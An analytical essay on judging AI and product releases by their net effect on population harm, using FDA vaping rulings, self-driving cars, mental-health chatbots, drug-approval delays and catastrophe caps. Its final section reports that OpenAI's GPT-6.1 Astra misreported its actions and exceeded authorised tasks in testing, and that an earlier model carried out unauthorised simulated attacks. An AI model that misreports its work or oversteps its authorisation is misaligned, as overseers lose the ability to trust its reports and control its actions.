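FDA has been making estimates of this kind for e-cigarettes for several years. In 2014 it explained that the effect on the population would depend on how many smokers quit, how many young people started, and how many smokers used both cigarettes and e-cigarettes. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes this explanation in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) and describes how FDA has applied it since.

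FDA has declined to list criteria that every product must meet, but flavour has decided most cases. The agency found that teenagers have little interest in tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, while fruit, sweets and other flavours are among the main reasons they use e-cigarettes. As many as 2.55 million young Americans used e-cigarettes in 2022. FDA therefore expects the maker of a flavoured product to show that it helps adult smokers switch or cut down more than a tobacco-flavoured product does. Courts call this the comparative-efficacy standard.

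An invented example shows why the comparison matters. Suppose that 12 of every 100 smokers who try a mango e-cigarette give up cigarettes, compared with 10 of every 100 who try a tobacco-flavoured one. If the product does a tenth of the harm of cigarettes, each smoker who switches offsets the harm to nine non-smoking teenagers who start using it. Counting all 12 smokers as a benefit of the mango flavour, it would take 108 teenagers to cancel that benefit. But ten of the 12 would have switched with the tobacco flavour anyway, so the mango flavour adds only two, and 18 teenagers would cancel its benefit.

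Few makers have had evidence for such a comparison. NicQuid, which makes nicotine liquids, submitted surveys taken at a single point in time. FDA rejected them because they did not evaluate the company's own products or compare flavours. The agency wanted a randomized trial, a study that followed smokers over time, or other equally reliable evidence. It also gave little weight to NicQuid's promised limits on sales, because young people had obtained e-cigarettes despite similar limits.

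FDA has refused far more products than it has allowed. Under President Biden it denied more than a million applications for sweet- or fruit-flavoured products, according to CBS News' *Fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults OK'd by FDA*. HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes Fruit-Flavored Vapes for Adults* (2026) reported that Americans could lawfully buy 45 e-cigarettes by May 2026. Most of them are tobacco-flavoured. FDA authorized a few menthol products because their makers showed an added benefit for adult smokers. FDA's memo on Juul's menthol e-cigarettes ran to more than 90 pages and drew on research involving 50,000 people.

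### What the courts decided

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, makers of flavoured e-liquids argued that FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. The Fifth Circuit agreed and set aside FDA's refusals of their applications as arbitrary, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this was an error. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that "we cannot say that the FDA improperly changed its position" on scientific evidence or comparative efficacy. The Court sent one question back because the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong test to decide whether FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans was harmless, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*.

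According to Howe (2025), in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that FDA had given vape makers some flexibility in the form of their evidence while keeping to its statutory duty. The ruling was about whether FDA had treated the companies lawfully, so it didn't establish that FDA had correctly estimated the effect on smokers and teenagers.

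The Supreme Court also left open whether FDA should have published the comparative-efficacy standard as a proposed rule and invited comments. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal of a menthol e-cigarette and called the standard "a balancing test, not a ban", as quoted by the FDA Law Blog. It decided that case under the tobacco statute. In August the same court considered NicQuid's argument under general administrative law and cancelled the refusal in that case, because the standard worked as a binding rule and FDA should have asked for comments first. In the same month a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, found that FDA had adopted the standard properly, according to *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored Products* (Mealey's, 2026).

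A reviewer of AI could face the same dispute. Population estimates are so open-ended that the reviewer will want a simpler test to apply to every developer. A developer that fails the test will argue that the reviewer made a rule without following rulemaking procedure. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that FDA may still use its comparative test if the agency adopts it properly.

### Locking out new users

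A maker can also improve a product's estimated effect on the population by keeping newcomers away. In May 2026 FDA authorized mango and blueberry e-cigarettes from Glas, the first it had authorized in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. Users have to verify their age with government identification and pair the device with a phone, and the device stops working when it is away from the phone. According to FDA (2026), most adults completed the age check, while young people could not.

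Smokers who used the mango and blueberry flavours did not do better, by a statistically significant margin, than those who used a tobacco flavour. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reported FDA's reasoning that the company "did not have to demonstrate added adult benefit" because young people were unlikely to use the device. That reasoning depends entirely on the device's lock. If the lock works, the flavours bring in no new users, so there is no added harm for them to offset.

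Yolonda Richardson, who heads the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, thinks that FDA relied on an unproven technology. *FDA's Authorization of Fruit-Flavored Glas E-Cigarettes Is Big Step Backward* (Richardson, 2026) quotes FDA's draft guidance from two months earlier, which mentioned a "current lack of real world experience" with age-verification locks. A test in which teenagers fail the age check is also weaker evidence than a year of sales, because outside the test some teenagers could get older friends to unlock the device. Its random biometric checks should make lending harder. Outsiders can't easily assess the rest of the evidence, because FDA's memo is six pages long and doesn't say how many smokers Glas studied.

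### When users can switch to a similar product

When FDA restricted flavoured cartridges such as Juul's in 2020, many young people moved to disposable e-cigarettes in the same flavours. FDA described the rise in disposables as substantial and offsetting. Many of the flavours it has refused are still sold illegally in shops, according to Good Morning America's *Unanimous Supreme Court upholds FDA block of flavored vapes*. So a refusal doesn't remove a flavour from the baseline, and one more authorization may hardly change what people smoke or vape.

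Suppose that 10,000 smokers and 2,000 teenagers would buy a new e-cigarette. Smoking does ten units of harm per person and vaping does one. If all the smokers would otherwise have kept smoking and all the teenagers would have used nothing, the product would prevent 90,000 units of harm and cause 2,000. But suppose that 95 percent of both groups would otherwise have used a similar e-cigarette. The product then affects only 500 smokers and 100 teenagers, so it prevents 4,500 units and causes 100. The net benefit is a twentieth of the first estimate. If those 500 smokers would also have used another e-cigarette, the product would do slightly more harm than good, and few surveys could be precise enough to distinguish 95 percent from 100 percent.

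This makes it hard to say how well the tobacco standard has worked. Teenage vaping has fallen to its lowest level in ten years, and many people credit the refusals and the wider crackdown. But nobody knows how many teenagers would be vaping if FDA had authorized the million products it refused, particularly as some of them stayed on sale. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds complain that FDA's slowness makes the problem worse, because its reviews run years past the legal deadline while illegal Chinese products flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. While it lasts, a delay has the same effect on the population estimate as a refusal.

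Chatbots are at least as easy to replace as e-cigarettes. If a reviewer refuses one assistant, most of its likely users can open another the same day, so nearly all estimates for single products will be close to zero and almost meaningless. The reviewer would learn more by estimating the effect of a rule that covers similar products together, for example by comparing a market in which every assistant must pass a test on medical emergencies with one in which none has to.

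### Self-driving cars

This method is easier to apply to road safety because police and insurers already record crashes, and governments know roughly how far people drive. But deaths are rare enough that measuring their rate requires a great deal of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule used earlier for clean tests (three divided by the number of trials), a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would need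 to drive about 8.8 billion miles.

Companies' cars have since driven far enough to compare more common outcomes. Waymo's cars in the United States had travelled 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025. Peer-reviewed research by the company found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo also claims 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, using Waymo's data, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety rules, cites all these results but cautions that they come from one operator and that none of the driving was in Britain.

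The mileage is still too low to draw many conclusions about deaths. At the national rate in RAND's calculation, human drivers would be expected to have 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet exactly as deadly would have a better than even chance of having none.

Nor do these comparisons show what passengers would have done without Waymo. They measure the risk per mile against human drivers, but some passengers would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. British law deals with this by setting two aims. Under section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must write safety principles with a view to securing that:

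- authorized vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers"
- road safety in Great Britain is better with the vehicles than it would otherwise be.

The first aim compares the vehicle with a driver, and the second compares the whole country with and without the vehicles. Both aims govern the principles that the secretary uses to decide whether a particular vehicle can drive itself safely, but neither is a test that each car must pass by itself.

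A car can meet one of the two aims and fail the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose that average drivers cause 10 serious injuries per 100 million miles, careful and competent drivers cause 6, and bus travel causes 1 per 100 million passenger miles. A self-driving car that causes 5 meets the first aim. If half of its passengers would otherwise have driven and half would have taken a bus, then over 100 million miles the car prevents 2.5 injuries by replacing driving and adds 2 by replacing bus travel, so injuries fall by 0.5. If 60 percent would have taken a bus, injuries rise by 0.4, and the car fails the second aim. A car that causes 8 injuries fails the first aim but would still reduce injuries if it replaced only average drivers.

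The Department for Transport expects cars that meet the first aim to also achieve the second. It reasons that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is a good argument for journeys people would otherwise have driven themselves, but it doesn't cover journeys they would have made by bus. The department also rejected a stricter standard, partly because it would delay the cars and whatever safety benefits they bring.

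It decided against a numerical target too. For some time, British trials will be too small to show whether a fleet has, say, 20 percent fewer collisions than human drivers, and crash statistics will arrive too late to help with the first authorization. The draft principles instead describe how a car should behave, and the secretary must report each year on how far the fleet is meeting both aims. One principle says that cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The formula has no such condition, so it would count a fleet that saved 50 drivers and killed 20 more cyclists as an improvement, even though that fleet might well breach this principle.

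### Chatbots and mental health

Some people in distress who talk to general chatbots would otherwise see a therapist or ring a friend, while others would talk to no one. Researchers have evidence about parts of a release's effect on the population, mostly the parts that are easiest to study.

The best evidence of benefit comes from trials in which the comparison group gets nothing new. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell over four weeks by about 6.1 points with the chatbot and about 2.6 points on the waiting list. The difference, about 3.5 points, can be attributed to the chatbot.

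This result belongs in the row for people who would otherwise have used nothing. It gives no information about people who leave a therapist for a chatbot. Therabot was also built for treatment, and staff monitored its conversations, whereas most people use general-purpose assistants without such monitoring. The trial was also far too small to detect rare, serious harms. Even if none of the roughly 100 people with access had been seriously harmed, that would only have ruled out rates above about 3 percent.

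Developers can observe very large numbers of users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

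That is an alarming number, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely. Many of these people would have been in crisis without it, and some may have opened ChatGPT because they were in crisis. OpenAI published an estimate of *n*, the number of people at risk, but the reviewer also needs the difference between *a* and *b*. If talking to the chatbot lowers each person's chance of dying that week by 1 in 100,000, it prevents 12 deaths a week, or about 620 a year. If it raises the chance by the same amount, it causes as many deaths, and the published rate is the same in both cases. A later fall in the rate would also be ambiguous, because users might be feeling better or might have stopped confiding in the chatbot.

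On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI judged 91 percent of its new model version's responses acceptable, against 77 percent for the previous version. This comparison is useful for estimating the effect on people who move from an older system, but it measures only the quality of the responses, not what happened to the people who read them.

Other studies have the same gap, whether they suggest harm or benefit. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), the Brookings proposal on companion chatbots, cites research that linked heavy, long-term use to greater loneliness. In that study, researchers at OpenAI and MIT had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned the kind of conversation, but participants decided how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Bernstein also cites a survey of students who used the companion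 chatbot Replika, in which 3 percent said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Nobody knows how many of them would have recovered without it, or whether other users got worse and never answered a survey.

A developer could get better evidence by releasing changes to randomly chosen groups of users at different times. If it gave a new crisis safeguard to a random half of its users a month early, it could ask volunteers in both halves about emergency visits and contact with a therapist. Comparing their answers would show the effect of the safeguard, but not of the chatbot as a whole. To measure the chatbot's overall effect, the developer would need a comparison group without access to any similar chatbot, and such people are getting harder to find. Withholding a chatbot from people in crisis would also be hard to justify if the researchers expected it to help.

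### Early access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

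The claim that early access lowers total risk is almost entirely about *N*, the harm to non-users. If a company fixes a flaw in a phone's operating system, everyone with that phone benefits, and hardly any of them will have used the model. Early access is very likely safer than releasing the model to everyone on the same day, but whether it is safer than giving the model to nobody depends on how soon attackers will get something similar from another source and how much defenders can fix before then.

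Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers will have an equivalent model in six months whatever Anthropic does. They could then exploit 1,000 serious flaws, each leading to ten break-ins. With early access to Anthropic's model, defenders find 600 of the flaws and write repairs for 400 of them in time. Three-quarters of the affected computers install the repairs, which prevents 3,000 of the 10,000 break-ins.

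Early access can also cause break-ins. Giving more organisations access makes theft of the model more likely. If it adds a 5 percent chance that criminals get the model early and carry out 20,000 extra break-ins, the expected increase is 1,000. Attackers can also study a repair to learn about the flaw it fixes, then attack computers that haven't installed it. If that leads to another 500 break-ins, early access still prevents 1,500 more than it causes. But if only a quarter of computers installed the repairs, it would prevent 1,000 break-ins and cause 1,500.

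The result therefore depends heavily on the people who write and install repairs, and the number of flaws found is a poor measure of success. When Anthropic announced the project, it reported thousands of serious flaws but said maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of those it had found. A low figure is unsurprising so soon after the discoveries, but a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may be unable to handle fifty urgent reports at once.

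Attackers can also move to other targets, much as teenagers moved from cartridges to disposables. In the example, if half of the 3,000 break-ins the repairs prevented happened elsewhere instead, the benefit of early access would disappear. Small hospitals and local councils might be worse off than before, because they install repairs late and had no access to the model.

Anthropic could learn more about the scheme's effect by choosing at random which eligible open-source projects get access first, then counting the attacks that exploit flaws in each group's software over the following months. It would also have to count attacks on organisations that use neither group's software, to find out whether attackers had switched targets. Comparing organisations inside the scheme with those outside it would not isolate the scheme's effect, because companies such as Apple and Microsoft had better security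 before they joined.

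## Deciding when evidence is incomplete or the standards disagree

Once the evidence is available, a reviewer can ask whether the system meets a safety standard and whether releasing it would lower total harm. The answers can conflict. The table illustrates the four possible combinations of answers with invented examples. It uses the safety rule from the opening example, which allows at most 200 serious injuries a year.

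| Release | Injuries without it | Injuries with it | Safety limit | Population risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair-advice app that replaces a worse one | 180 | 120 | passes | passes |
| Medication planner for people who managed well without one | 300 | 500 | fails | fails |
| Symptom checker that draws people away from a nurse helpline | 90 | 150 | passes | fails |
| General assistant from the opening example | 1,000 | 600 | fails | passes |

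If the figures are right, the reviewer can approve the repair app and refuse the medication planner. For the other two systems, partial approval may be better than full approval or refusal.

Suppose the symptom checker has three million users and injures 50 per million each year. Two million of them would otherwise have called the helpline, where the rate is 10 per million. The other million have no helpline and would have done nothing, in which case 70 per million would have been injured. Releasing the symptom checker everywhere would add 60 injuries a year, but releasing it only in places without a helpline would prevent 20.

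The general assistant does the most good if only the ten million users of the older assistant can have it. Injuries then fall from 1,000 to 500, whereas they would fall only to 600 if newcomers joined. The assistant still breaks the safety rule. The reviewer could satisfy the rule by admitting only four million users, who would have 200 injuries, but the six million left with the older assistant would have another 600, for a total of 800. If she has any discretion, she could protect more people by temporarily approving the assistant for all existing users, on condition that the developer reduces the injury rate.

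A reviewer can also approve some uses and not others. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that different uses of AI in health care need separate analyses of risk and benefit. It cites a 2026 study in which a language model rated 52 percent of medical emergencies as less urgent than they were. Given that result, a reviewer might approve the model for hospital paperwork but not for advising patients. With a general chatbot, such a restriction can work only as well as the developer can recognise the forbidden questions.

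### Releasing in stages

When the reviewer doesn't know whether a system is helpful or harmful, she can let a small group use it first. Suppose a new assistant has an 80 percent chance of preventing 400 injuries a year and a 20 percent chance of causing 5,000 more. Six months of use would show which it does, and she would withdraw it if it were harmful. The table compares her options over two years.

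| Decision | Change if helpful | Change if harmful | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone at once | −800 | +2,500 | −140 |
| Release to a tenth of users for six months, then to everyone | −620 | +250 | −446 |

The staged release does best because it exposes few people if the assistant turns out to be harmful. But if the assistant is helpful, a staged release prevents 180 fewer injuries than giving it to everyone from the start. If the possible harm were smaller, at fewer than 1,600 extra injuries a year, that loss would outweigh the protection, and she should release the assistant to everyone at once.

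Staged release works only if the developer can still withdraw the system and use by a small group can reveal the harm. Developers can't withdraw the copies of an open-weight model already in circulation, even if harm appears in the first six months. A harm expected once in thousands of years will almost certainly not occur during the trial, so a trial without such harm is hardly any evidence against the danger.

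### The two errors

A reviewer can approve a harmful system or refuse a useful one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, by critics of the agency, warns against counting only the harmful approvals. Faster drug approval might lead to hundreds of deaths from bad drugs but save thousands of people by getting them good drugs sooner.

Regulators have reason to fear approving a harmful product more than delaying or rejecting a useful one. *New Rules for New Drugs* recounts how Frances Kelsey, an FDA official, held up the sedative thalidomide around 1960 because of reports of nerve damage. While she waited, researchers found that the drug caused severe birth defects, and President Kennedy later gave her an award. Officials who approve a drug rarely get that kind of attention unless something goes wrong. Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner quoted by Econlib, said that Congress had held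 too many hearings criticising approvals for the agency to count.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Kevin Hassett's comparison between AI and drugs, applies this argument to AI. It claims that people blame the FDA when a drug has an unexpected effect, but nobody blames it for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died while effective treatments were delayed. It argues that a reviewer of AI would be similarly overcautious and could do more harm, because delaying a general-purpose model could slow progress across the whole economy. The essay also argues that large companies could survive such delays better than startups, and that requiring approval for tools that generate speech may be unconstitutional.

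An AI reviewer might also face pressure to approve models. In May 2026 President Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI, saying it "could have been a blocker", even though the draft made review voluntary. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken with Trump in the preceding hours. A company whose model is held back knows what it has lost and can appeal directly to the president, whereas patients who die waiting for a drug are mostly anonymous.

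### The figures on drug delay

The essay attributes tens of thousands of deaths per decade to FDA delays. That estimate probably comes from Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985). Gieringer looked at how far death rates from diseases such as stroke, tuberculosis and pneumonia fell between 1950 and 1977, and estimated how much of the fall was due to drugs. He based these "best guess" estimates, as he called them, on mortality statistics and conversations with medical experts, not on a count of people who died waiting for particular drugs.

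Gieringer estimated that drugs had lowered the annual death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people over those 27 years, with the reduction growing by about 2 to 4 per 100,000 each year. In a population of roughly 200 million, delaying that progress by one year would cause about 37,000 to 76,000 deaths per decade. He reduced the lower figure to 32,000 by leaving out tuberculosis, then scaled the range to the FDA's approval times of 8 to 19 months, which gave 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade.

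The calculation assumes that a delay in approval postpones every later benefit by the same amount. Gieringer warned that this could make the estimate too high, because drugs for high blood pressure were underused for years after approval. In addition, drugs approved before 1962, when the FDA's delays were fairly short, saved most of the lives in his data. But he left out non-fatal illness and drugs that regulation kept companies from developing.

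He compared this cost with about 5,000 deaths and injuries per decade that FDA prevented, or 10,000 in the worst case. But that benefit includes only the harm FDA prevented beyond what foreign regulators did, while the cost covers FDA's entire approval time. The mismatch may not have mattered much then, because a government study had found approval 6 to 18 months faster in four out of five foreign countries. Still, his comparison supports a faster FDA better than it supports having no approval requirement.

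The essay also claims that delays to beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, caused thousands of deaths a year. In 1979 the pharmacologist Wardell, in *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, estimated that one of them, practolol, would save at least 10,000 Americans a year if doctors used it optimally after heart attacks. According to Gieringer, nobody ever submitted practolol to FDA, and its side effects became known only after 250,000 patient-years of use in Britain. His own best example is timolol. After a study showed that timolol prevented second heart attacks, FDA took seven months to approve it for that use. The agency estimated that this use could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, so the wait may have led to 4,000 to 5,800 deaths, assuming patients would have received the drug immediately. A similar drug was already on sale, but doctors were reluctant to prescribe it for an unapproved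 use.

The essay's most misleading figure is the 10 to 15 years it gives for a drug, which it contrasts with the 10 to 15 months within which AI models are replaced. Those years run from a drug's discovery to its registration and include inventing and testing it, so it is wrong to treat them all as a delay that an AI reviewer would impose. FDA's review averaged 34 months in a government study that Wardell cites, and still took over 32 months at the end of the 1980s, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*. The institute, a critic of FDA, blames the agency's requirements for much of the growth in testing time, so review time alone understates the effect of regulation.

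More recent evidence comes from laws under which drug companies pay fees to fund faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years. The gain is an economic benefit converted into years of life, and NBER's research summary, *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, cautions that the calculation combines all classes of drug. Even so, this is good evidence that slow review can cause deaths, and that a regulator can work faster without giving up its power to reject drugs.

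For AI, the harm from a delay depends on how much better the new system is than what people already have. In the population example from the previous section, the release saves 35 lives a year, so a three-month review would lead to about nine more deaths.

### Harm that cannot be reversed

People who want approval before release often reply that some AI harms could not be repaired. Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneering AI researcher, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams that month, makes the legal version of the argument. It says that insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims of a chemical plant explosion, but nothing can compensate for a catastrophe that destroys a society, so the only useful rules are those that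 apply beforehand.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug-style approval fits frontier models poorly, partly because AI harm may spread. A bad reaction to a drug usually harms only the patient, and a regulator can stop prescriptions once reports accumulate. If a model copied itself to other computers, or helped someone release a contagious pathogen, withdrawing it might be too late to contain the harm.

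Deaths caused by a delay are irreversible too. But they happen gradually, and the reviewer can reverse a refusal, whereas some releases can do unlimited damage before she can change her mind. In the population example, a one-year delay causes 35 deaths. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, the delay is worthwhile as long as the extra year of work lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 29,000.

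But waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Gieringer argues that Kelsey's delay worked largely by luck. Thalidomide's effects did not show up in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, so further laboratory tests might well have missed them. The evidence came from European families who had already taken the drug. If every country had waited, the United States might have approved it and suffered the disaster itself. A reviewer who delays an AI system should therefore be able to name the test, repair or safeguard she is waiting for.

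### An unlikely catastrophe in the sum

The population example, in which the release saved 35 lives a year, counted only ordinary harm. Suppose the system might also contribute to an event that kills a million people. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, that adds 100 expected deaths a year, and the release causes 65 more deaths than it prevents. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it adds 10, and the release still saves 25 lives a year. The expected deaths caused and prevented are equal when the chance is about 1 in 29,000.

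No feasible test can tell these chances apart. Under the rule for clean trials, excluding a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years of use without a catastrophe. The reviewer has to rely on expert estimates based on what the model can do, who might misuse it and how well the safeguards work. If she thinks the two figures equally likely, the expected toll is 55 and she refuses the release. If she gives the higher figure a 1 in 4 chance, the toll is 32.5 and she narrowly approves it. A developer could win approval by persuading her to give the higher figure less weight, though neither of them can check what weight is right.

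This is one reason to judge catastrophic risk separately. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose sorting systems by expected harm into categories such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". If no safeguard can reduce a system's expected harm to an acceptable level, the developer should not deploy it. They think nobody can yet measure benefits well enough to count them, so they would concentrate on harm until that improves. It is hard to predict how much a particular model will help to cure cancer, and harder to compare economic growth with deaths in a terrorist attack.

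A catastrophe may also do harm beyond the deaths it causes. A million deaths in one event could overwhelm hospitals and bring down a government, while the same number spread over decades would not. A reviewer could add those effects to the sum, but they would be as hard to estimate as the chance of the event.

The objection to a separate cap is that deaths that happen one at a time matter as much as deaths that happen together. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000 and the cap is 1 in 200,000, refusing approval leads to 25 more expected deaths a year. Established risk management sometimes allows this kind of trade. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk can be acceptable if equal or greater reductions are made elsewhere. They leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out a whole AI model. The essay against an FDA for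 AI doesn't discuss caps, but it argues that any safety evaluation must count the benefits lost through delay, which a strict cap would ignore.

### Lower total risk, higher risk for some people

A release can also reduce total deaths by moving danger from one group to another. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to see first. The system prevents 60 deaths a year among patients who speak the local language well and causes 25 among patients whose descriptions it misunderstands. Total deaths fall by 35 a year, so the system passes the population test. But the 25 patients who die because of it had no say in the hospital's choice of software.

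Public health officials accept some risks of this kind, and vaccination is the usual example. Polio killed about 1.3 in every 100,000 Americans in 1950 and almost none by 1960, a fall that Gieringer attributes to drugs and vaccines. The oral polio vaccine, introduced soon afterwards, paralysed roughly one person for every few million doses. Officials could defend it because nobody knew in advance who would be paralysed, and while polio was common, nearly every child was safer with the vaccine than without. Vaccination also protected people who couldn't be vaccinated, because fewer people around them carried the virus.

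The first of these defences fails for the hospital's system because the patients whom the system endangers can be identified beforehand, and each of them is worse off from the start. The defence also fails for victims of AI-assisted crime if they get nothing from the system that helped the criminal.

Vaccination policy also limits the harm that officials accept in exchange for saving lives. In 1955 a defective polio vaccine made by Cutter killed 11 people and injured about 200 more. Officials withdrew it, even though polio vaccination as a whole was saving many more lives. The United States stopped using the oral polio vaccine in 2000, once the wild virus was gone from the country and an injected vaccine could protect children without the risk of paralysis. Doctors also exempt people with a known allergy to a vaccine. In each case, the benefit to the majority did not justify an avoidable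 harm. The hospital could follow the same principle by having a nurse assess the patients whom the system misunderstands. It would then still save the 60 lives without causing the 25 deaths.

Refusing approval can also be unfair. Gieringer objects that drug approval sacrifices benefits for one class of patients to protect others. He would let people buy unapproved drugs with clear warnings and decide for themselves. That could work for a chatbot whose main danger is to its own users, provided they understand the warning. It would not protect people who never chose the product. Gieringer makes a possible exception for antibiotics because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect others.

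### A cap followed by a population test

A two-part rule would refuse any system whose chance of causing a catastrophe is above a fixed cap, then apply the population test to the rest. The table compares this rule with the plain sum, using a cap of 1 in 50,000 a year and again assuming that a catastrophe kills a million people.

| Change in ordinary deaths | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected change in total | Plain sum | Two-part rule |
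|---|---|---|---|---|
| −35 | 1 in 100,000 | −25 | approve | approve |
| −35 | 1 in 10,000 | +65 | refuse | refuse |
| +20 | 1 in 100,000 | +30 | refuse | refuse |
| −500 | 1 in 10,000 | −400 | approve | refuse |

The rules give different results only for the system that prevents 500 ordinary deaths. If the estimates are right, the cap leads to 400 more deaths a year on average. But if the experts' estimate was ten times too low and the chance is really 1 in 1,000, approval would lead to 500 more deaths a year on average. Adopting the cap means deciding that large, well-measured benefits cannot offset a danger that nobody can measure.

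A reviewer still has to estimate whether a system's risk is above or below the threshold of 1 in 50,000, but the rules can settle in advance whether to approve the system if she can't tell. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers that grow with the possible measurement error and the severity of the harm. With a tenfold buffer, a developer would have to show that the chance of harm is below 1 in 500,000. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI companies often leave such buffers out of their own thresholds.

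The reviewer should keep counting catastrophic deaths in the population test even after a system has passed the cap. Otherwise she could approve a system that prevents 10 ordinary deaths but has a 1 in 60,000 chance of catastrophe, which adds about 17 expected deaths. Under the cap, the risk of catastrophe can add at most 20 expected deaths, so any system that prevents more than 20 ordinary deaths passes the population test, whatever its true chance of catastrophe below the cap. The estimate of that chance is the least reliable number in the calculation, and the cap keeps it from deciding most cases.

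Caputo and colleagues think governments should set the cap after public deliberation, because companies should not dictate how much risk everyone else bears. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A cap for each model would let the total risk rise as the number of models grows. Twenty models at the limit would together carry a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,500, so a regulator would need a limit for all of them combined.

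A small translation model should pass the cap easily, because tests can show that it lacks the abilities needed for a catastrophe. Developers of the most capable models may be unable to show that the chance of a catastrophe is low enough. A strict cap would then in effect ban those models until the evidence improved, and lawmakers who adopt one should be prepared for that. They would also need a separate fairness rule, because a system could pass both parts and still leave the hospital's 25 patients to die.

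### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI applied its own safety standard and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in the company's testing than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

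The same model was better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. This improvement may be related to the loss of control, since a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also go past a limit its user set. Jain acknowledged a trade-off, but OpenAI did not accept less control in exchange for greater usefulness.

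A population test might have given the same answer. Many GPT-6.1 Astra users would otherwise have used GPT-6 Astra, which was already available and stayed within its limits more reliably. The new model would have passed only if its better work prevented enough harm to offset the harm from its overstepping. OpenAI's test results alone can't show whether it would have, because they measure the model's behaviour and not the injuries or losses that would follow.

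OpenAI evidently did not require each model to be safer than the last. The UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had released that model anyway, although the institute tested it with the company's cyber filters switched off.

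A staged release would have been a poor alternative for GPT-6.1 Astra. It depends on noticing problems while few people are exposed, which is harder when a model misreports its own actions. A release limited to closely supervised work might have been safer, but users would have had to check records of what the model did instead of relying on its reports.

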